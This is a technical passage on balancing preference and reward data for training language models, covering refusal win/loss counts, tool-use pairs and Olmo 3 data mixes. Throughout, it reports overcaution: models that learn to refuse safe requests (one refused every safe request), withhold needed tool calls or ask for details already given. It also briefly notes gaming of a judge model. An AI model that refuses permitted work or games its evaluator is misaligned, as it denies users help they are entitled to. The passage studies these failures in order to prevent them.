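Run labels are easier to collect because the developer needs to judge only how the task turned out, but they are less precise. If a run has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of runs have no mistakes, and a failed run has 1.5 wrong steps on average. If DPO treats the failed run as the rejected answer, it also lowers the probability of the other 8.5 steps, which were correct. Identical steps at the start of both runs cancel out, but later ones usually don't. The developer should also leave the tools' results out of the loss, since the model didn't write them.

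Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE-RL*, scored whole runs against a rubric. One model writes tasks and rubrics, and another attempts the tasks. The first model has to call a relevant tool before it writes criteria that depend on a tool's output, which makes it less likely to require, say, a train that doesn't exist. A judge model then finds the share $s$ of criteria that a run meets, and the reward is

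$$r = 0.8\,s + 0.2\cdot\mathbb{1}[s=1]$$

where the second term is a bonus for meeting them all. RL compares 16 runs for each task.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 travel-planning requests that need tools such as flight search, navigation and weather. Experts calibrated the rubrics, which cover plan quality and correct tool use. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's pass rate from 47.0% to 59.9%. Without the requirement to call tools before writing criteria, the pass rate rose to 54.9%. GPT-5.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what scores well with that judge.

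The method also compares two groups of whole runs. In one group, the model gets written notes on what its earlier attempts missed. The model learns to imitate its behaviour with the notes only if the notes raised the average reward by more than 0.05, which happened in 72% of groups on the travel tasks. Without this condition, the pass rate fell to 52.3%. Comparisons of whole runs therefore also seem to need a clear quality gap.

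This reward only adds up criteria, so asking permission would have to be a separate requirement. A run that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.72, even if the one it misses is asking before deleting a meeting. A run that stops to ask, and so meets only five, scores 0.40.

The two kinds of label suit different criteria. Tool choice, arguments and permission are judged at particular steps, so a pair can branch where the model went wrong. The faithfulness of the final report depends on everything before it, so annotators have to see the whole run even if the pair differs only in the last message.

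### When caution goes too far

Preference training on When2Call made the 8-billion-parameter model less likely to call a tool when it should. On 1,295 test questions for which the model had the right tool and all the details it needed, it produced 138 refusals, compared with 7 after ordinary SFT, and 148 unnecessary requests for information, up from 20. These counts may overstate the problem, because the training data contained refusals worded much like those in the test, and the model's accuracy on BFCL calls didn't fall. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the wording can distort this kind of test.

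When2Call tried to prevent excessive caution by making a tool call the right move in 4,500 of the 10,500 preference examples and each of the other two moves right in 3,000. Excessive caution developed easily in the smaller model, which began calling tools too rarely once its SFT data included ordinary questions paired with random, unrelated tools.

Pairs about permission carry the same risk if the chosen answer always asks or stops, just as safety pairs that always favour refusal can lead to over-refusal. Mirrored pairs can prevent this. If the user adds "cancel my other meeting if you have to", the chosen answer should cancel it and book the call, and the rejected answer should ask for permission the user has already given. Across the finished data, the presence of a tool call, like any other shortcut feature, should predict the chosen answer no better than a coin toss.

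When2Call also lacks questions that a model should answer directly. A model trained on its pairs alone could learn never to rely on its own knowledge when it has tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) fills this gap with 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models can mostly solve the easy tasks without tools, so calls are usually unnecessary, but they almost never solve the hard ones without a tool. Most models solve the medium tasks only some of the time without tools, so whether a call is needed depends on the model. Before labelling pairs for these medium tasks, a developer should have the model attempt them several times without tools.

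## Balancing the slices: a reward model that refused safe requests

When OpenAI first trained a model with its human safety labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set. Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons. Mu and colleagues traced the failure to an imbalance in the comparisons, where refusals won far more often than they lost.

Annotators had collected and scored four answers to each safety-related prompt. A good refusal ranked first when the prompt called for one, while a refusal of a safe prompt should have ranked near the bottom. But OpenAI had instructed annotators to include diverse answers without specifying how many safe prompts needed a refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts got one. The training set therefore held about three good refusals for every bad one, even though it had 2,679 prompts of each kind.

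The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, so RL can produce a model that always refuses. Suppose helping scores 2.0 on a safe request and −2.0 on a harmful one, while refusing scores 1.9 on a safe request and 2.0 on a harmful one. If the model being trained can't distinguish the two kinds of request and 5% of them are harmful, helping scores 1.80 on average and refusing scores 1.905. Refusing scores higher on average whenever more than 2.4% of the requests are harmful. If a needless refusal scored 1.0 instead, that threshold would rise to 20%.

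To repair the data, OpenAI wrote about 50 refusals and, for every safe prompt, replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with one of them. The next model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of safe requests. The fixed list may have limited the repair, because a reward model could learn to give low scores to those particular wordings rather than to needless refusals in general. If the same refusals were also the preferred answers to harmful prompts, their wording alone would no longer indicate which answer was preferred.

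Mu and colleagues also tried a fix that didn't change the labels. They added the rule-based reward, which directly penalises needless refusals, to the corrected but still cautious reward model. Over-refusals in a medium-sized model fell by about 16 percentage points.

### Changing the ratio of prompts

Mu and colleagues also varied the prompts used in RL while keeping the rule-based reward. Raising the proportion of prompts that called for a hard refusal, relative to safe prompts, made the model safer but also made it refuse more safe requests. Using more safety-related prompts of all kinds also increased over-refusal, though by less, and its largest benefit was to the style of refusals.

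Balancing refusals against compliance involves a trade-off, but adding soft-refusal prompts did not. The original mix had too few of them, about a quarter as many as safe prompts, and the model handled the style badly. When the researchers raised the number to roughly match the safe prompts, the style improved and the other safety measures did not suffer.

These experiments varied prompts for RL, so they don't show what ratio of preference pairs works best for DPO.

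### Counting wins and losses

A developer can look for this kind of imbalance before training. For one behaviour at a time, take the pairs in which exactly one answer shows it. Let $W$ be the number of those pairs that the answer wins and $L$ the number it loses. Always picking that answer is right with probability

$$\frac{W}{W+L}$$

If refusals win three of every four such pairs, "prefer the refusal" is right 75% of the time, whatever the user asked. A reward model that could see only this trait would learn the rule as a score. Bradley–Terry fits the data best when $\sigma(r) = W/(W+L)$, which gives a refusal a head start of

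$$r = \ln\frac{W}{L}$$

The head start is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, at three to one, and zero at even counts. If refusals rarely appear in the other 99% of the data, the safety comparisons largely determine how the reward model scores refusals, which also suggests how 1% of the data could do so much damage.

The table shows invented counts for a dataset with three slices. Each cell gives wins, losses and the share won.

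| Behaviour | Factual | Safety | Tool use | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 50–350 (13%) | 900–300 (75%) | 150–450 (25%) | 1,100–1,100 (50%) |
| Hedging | 450–150 (75%) | 200–200 (50%) | 50–150 (25%) | 700–500 (58%) |
| Calling a tool | 120–80 (60%) | 20–20 (50%) | 700–300 (70%) | 840–400 (68%) |
| Writing the longer answer | 1,300–700 (65%) | 400–600 (40%) | 500–500 (50%) | 2,200–1,800 (55%) |

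Refusing looks perfectly balanced in the last column but is lopsided in every slice, the same problem that Curci and colleagues describe for shortcut features. Adding 600 safety pairs in which a needless refusal loses would balance the safety slice. Small cells also need caution, because chance alone can easily shift the share by eight points in a cell with only 40 pairs.

The model should refuse nearly all harmful requests and hardly any safe ones, so an even count of pairs that refusals win and lose isn't a target for its refusal rate. The even count means that the choice to refuse has to depend on the request's content. But this works only if crude cues don't separate harmful requests from safe ones. If refusals won on every prompt containing "kill" and lost on every prompt about cooking, the model would learn to react to one word even if the count were even. Safe prompts therefore need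 the same alarming vocabulary as harmful ones. XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, has prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and a developer can write similar prompts for training.

The balance also depends on how heavily each pair is weighted. Suppose a developer uses NVIDIA's weights of 1 to 3 for the strength of a preference, and annotators call a refusal "much better" than malware but a helpful answer only "slightly better" than a needless refusal. Equal numbers of the two kinds of pair then have the effect of a three-to-one ratio in favor of refusal, the same ratio that caused OpenAI's failure.

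### How two recent programmes divided their data

Developers more often publish the number of prompts in each domain than the wins and losses. Ai2 lists its sources in *Olmo 3* (2025), from which these shares follow:

| Domain | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: preference pairs | Think: preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Coding | 15% | 16% | 12% |
| Science | 5% | 13% | 11% |
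| Maths | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Tool use | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 31% | 22% | 29% |

"Other" includes logic puzzles, multilingual prompts and general collections such as UltraFeedback. The three sets have about 2.15 million, 260,000 and 200,000 prompts respectively.

A larger share of the preference data doesn't guarantee a better result. About a tenth of the Instruct preference prompts concerned safety, yet the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose only from 89.5 to 89.9. Neither model trained on a separate set of tool-use pairs, but both improved slightly on the Berkeley test of tool calls, the larger from 57.0 to 58.6 and the smaller from 48.9 to 49.6. The shares also don't show how many safety prompts have a needless refusal as the rejected response, which was the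 number that mattered most at OpenAI.

Ai2 reached the Instruct mix by experiment. It began with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, capping real chatbot conversations from WildChat at 35%. It then tested the effect of each domain, partly by combining 50,000 prompts from the starting mix with 50,000 from that domain. Surprisingly, adding coding prompts lowered scores on coding tests. Ai2 explains that the number of prompts in a domain doesn't determine how much the two answers differ in the skill being tested. A model may learn less about coding from a thousand prompts that each pair two equally good programs than from a hundred that each pair a working program with a broken one.

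Ai2's staff then used what they had learned to design nine mixes by hand, and kept the best one. The hand-designed mixes performed better than the random sample. The same search would have taken a lot of compute for the Think model because its reasoning answers are long, so Ai2 tried only the three best prompt distributions from the Instruct experiments.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower choice of slices, with more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. It reports that pairs help most when it is easier to tell good answers from bad than to list everything a good answer needs. Open-ended writing is an example, since a prompt usually has more than one good answer. This is a reason to choose slices by how much they can gain from comparisons, and to leave the others to SFT or RL.

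### Four places to correct an imbalance

Adding prompts is the most direct correction, provided that the new pairs include the missing behaviour on the side, chosen or rejected, that lacked it. Another thousand safe prompts would not have helped OpenAI much if only a third of them had a refusal among their responses.

Changing the loss weights requires no new data. In the invented table, tripling the weight of the 300 safety pairs in which refusals lose would remove the head start just as adding 600 pairs would. But training would include no new requests, and any labelling error among the 300 would also count three times. Reweighting is therefore a reasonable way to fix a moderate imbalance, but it is a poor substitute for collecting more pairs when the data has very few examples of one kind.

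A developer who uses RL can train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. Then, if refusals win too often in the safety data, they can't directly distort the helpfulness scores. The developer still has to decide how to combine the two scores. OpenAI added them in its rule-based method and multiplied them for GPT-5. Plain DPO has no separate scores to adjust, so the developer has to balance helpfulness and safety through the data and its weights.

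Slices can also go into different stages of training. Ai2 taught Olmo 3 Instruct to use tools during SFT, included safety in both SFT and preference training, and used RL for maths, coding, precise instructions and general chat. But a later stage can erode what an earlier one taught. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6, though the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 88.9 to 89.5.

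Ai2 saw a clearer case when it ran RL only on precise instructions. Chat scores fell as scores on those instructions rose. Mixing in the other domains kept chat scores high and gave similar gains on instructions. It can therefore be worth keeping a few examples from an earlier slice in a later stage, even if that stage isn't meant to improve the skill those examples teach.

### When datasets disagree

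A developer who combines public datasets also combines their annotators' standards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find those standards without listing them in advance. They turn each answer in a pair into a vector and subtract one vector from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a name, such as "refuses user's request". A regression then estimates how the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

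They applied the method to seven datasets and found direct contradictions between them. In votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In Anthropic's 2022 data, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Jokes helped slightly on Reddit and in LMArena but hurt in Anthropic's data.

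Mixing such sources can make a simple count of wins and losses misleading. If refusals of harmful requests win in one dataset and lose in the other, wins and losses may balance overall. A dataset that rewards necessary refusals and penalises needless ones could give the same count, but the mixed data would both reward and penalise refusals of harmful requests. The developer therefore has to count by source as well as by slice.

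Preferences in one slice can also conflict with those in another. Anthropic's annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, by 7 points, and disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected, by 14 points. By contrast, tool-use pairs reward a model for asking when the user has left out a meeting time, and factual pairs can reward an honest "I don't know". Adding a large general dataset could undo both behaviors, even though it contains no tool calls and few factual questions.

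Some apparent preferences reflect which prompts happen to be in the dataset. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to the subject seemed an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

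The researchers then tried to repair the LMArena data. They identified the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, where voters had typically preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that correctly refused it. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Performance on the other parts stayed within the margin of error.

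The original score was well below chance, so training on the votes had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. Relabelling a small, well-chosen group of pairs removed much of that preference, although the repaired model still got more than half the safety items wrong. Reversing the labels gives the developer's behaviour policy priority over the voters' preferences, which is appropriate if the pairs are meant to teach the policy. It also makes a refusal the preferred answer in up to 1,000 pairs. Without enough pairs in which a needless refusal loses, the developer could replace the preference for unsafe answers found in the LMArena data with the refusals of safe requests that OpenAI saw.

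### Safety pairs from one model or several

Balance also depends on who wrote the answers. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built safety pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in several ways and ran DPO on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, had GPT-4o judge how harmful the answers were, and also counted the answers that lacked stock refusal phrases. The table shows averages over the six models, and lower figures are better.

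| Source of the pairs | Judged most harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer beats the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's answer beats the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's answer beats the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Reward model picks from six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Reward model picks from all eleven models | 22% | 36% |
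| Reward model picks from the model's own answers | 14% | 54% |

Models learned safety best from their own answers when GPT-4o judged the results, but answers from the pool of eleven models did much better when the measure was refusal phrases. GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better guide, because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be harmless. Even so, the disagreement makes the advantage of a model's own answers less certain than it appears from the first column.

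Another problem with the first three rows is that nobody checked which answer was safer before labelling the outside answer as the winner. If the model had refused properly and the outside answer had complied, the pair rewarded the unsafe answer. In the last four rows, a person or a reward model compared the answers, so part of the large gap between the two groups may come from better labels rather than the choice of author.

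Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily GPT-4o's answers could be told apart from the model's own. A simple linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. The model could reduce its loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning about safety. Across the datasets, safety was best when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well. When it could hardly separate them, the answers may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

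The researchers couldn't identify the features responsible. They took the pairs with human-chosen answers, which had led one model to give harmful answers to 51% of requests, and removed one difference at a time. Matching average length lowered the rate to 49%, cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance raised it to 53%. A developer who balances the visible traits can still leave enough of an author's style in the answers for a model to predict the label.

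This seems to contradict Curci and colleagues, who found that general preference data from many models beat data from a single pair. But their pair was two different models, one of which always supplied the preferred answer. Wang's best data used one model for both sides, so authorship gave no clue to the label. The two studies agree that always taking preferred answers from one model and rejected answers from another is a poor design, but they differ on whether a judged pool of models is the best alternative. Wang's general benchmarks don't help to settle that, because scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 whatever the source, despite the paper's claim that answers from several models improve general performance.

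A model's own answers aren't automatically safe to use either. In Razin's experiment, training on pairs that mostly compared one refusal with another made the model refuse less often. Before training, a developer should check that enough of these pairs compare a refusal with a non-refusal.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a way to create that contrast. For the chosen answers to safety prompts, the model's developers compared refusals written by people with refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. When the chosen answer was written by a person, the rejected answer was the SFT model's normal response. The developers adopted the model's own refusals. Using the same model makes authorship a weaker clue to which answer was chosen, though the system prompt could still leave a recognisable style. The method helps only where the model's normal response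 isn't already a refusal.

### Tuning the mix

Ai2's experiments on SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct illustrate why each slice needs its own test. Ai2 added data from one domain at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples, trained an Olmo 2 model on each combination, and ran eight benchmarks. The table gives the average over all eight and four of the individual scores:

| Data added | Average | Precise instructions | Coding | Competition maths | Chat |
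|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 61.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 74.1 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Maths | 29.3 | 54.0 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 59.7 | 23.2 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 56.0 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The instruction, maths and chat data each raised the score they were meant to raise, and usually lowered another. Safety data gave the lowest average in the table, but none of the eight benchmarks measures safety, so the experiment could detect only the harm it did to other skills. A developer who judged by the average would have dropped the safety data.

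Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. If the total stays at 100,000 pairs, adding 10,000 safety pairs means removing 10,000 others, and either change could explain the result. If the total grows, the model also trains for longer. A developer can run both versions, or replace some of the pairs within a slice without changing any slice's size. OpenAI took the second approach in its repair, replacing answers but keeping the number of safe prompts the same.

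Each slice also needs paired tests, one for excessive caution and one for the opposite error. OpenAI's refuse-everything model got a perfect safety score, so a test of unsafe answers alone would have ranked it first. The following pairs extend the idea to other slices:

| Slice | Too cautious | Too bold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses to explain how to stop a Python process | Writes malware |
| Factual | Says "I don't know" to a question it usually gets right | Invents the date of a Nobel Prize |
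| Tool use | Asks for a meeting time the user has already given | Books the meeting at an invented time |
| Open-ended | Won't compare the arguments about a basic income | Presents a disputed conclusion as settled |

The developer should set an acceptable limit for each type of error before comparing mixes. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose limits that favour the mix with the best average.

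Small differences in test results may be noise. Mu and colleagues found that results varied a lot after RL, so they averaged five checkpoints from near the end of training. Their internal test had 588 safe prompts, 565 that called for a hard refusal and 185 for a soft one. If a model refuses 5% of the safe prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 0.9 percentage points. For a 75% success rate on soft-refusal style, it is about 3.2 points, so a two-point improvement would mean little.

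Trying many mixes and picking the highest scorer also tends to overstate how good that mix is. If nine mixes were equally good and random error gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would still be about 0.7 points above the average, in expectation. The developer should compare the winning mix with the starting one on prompts that weren't used to choose it, and run the paired tests again after RL.
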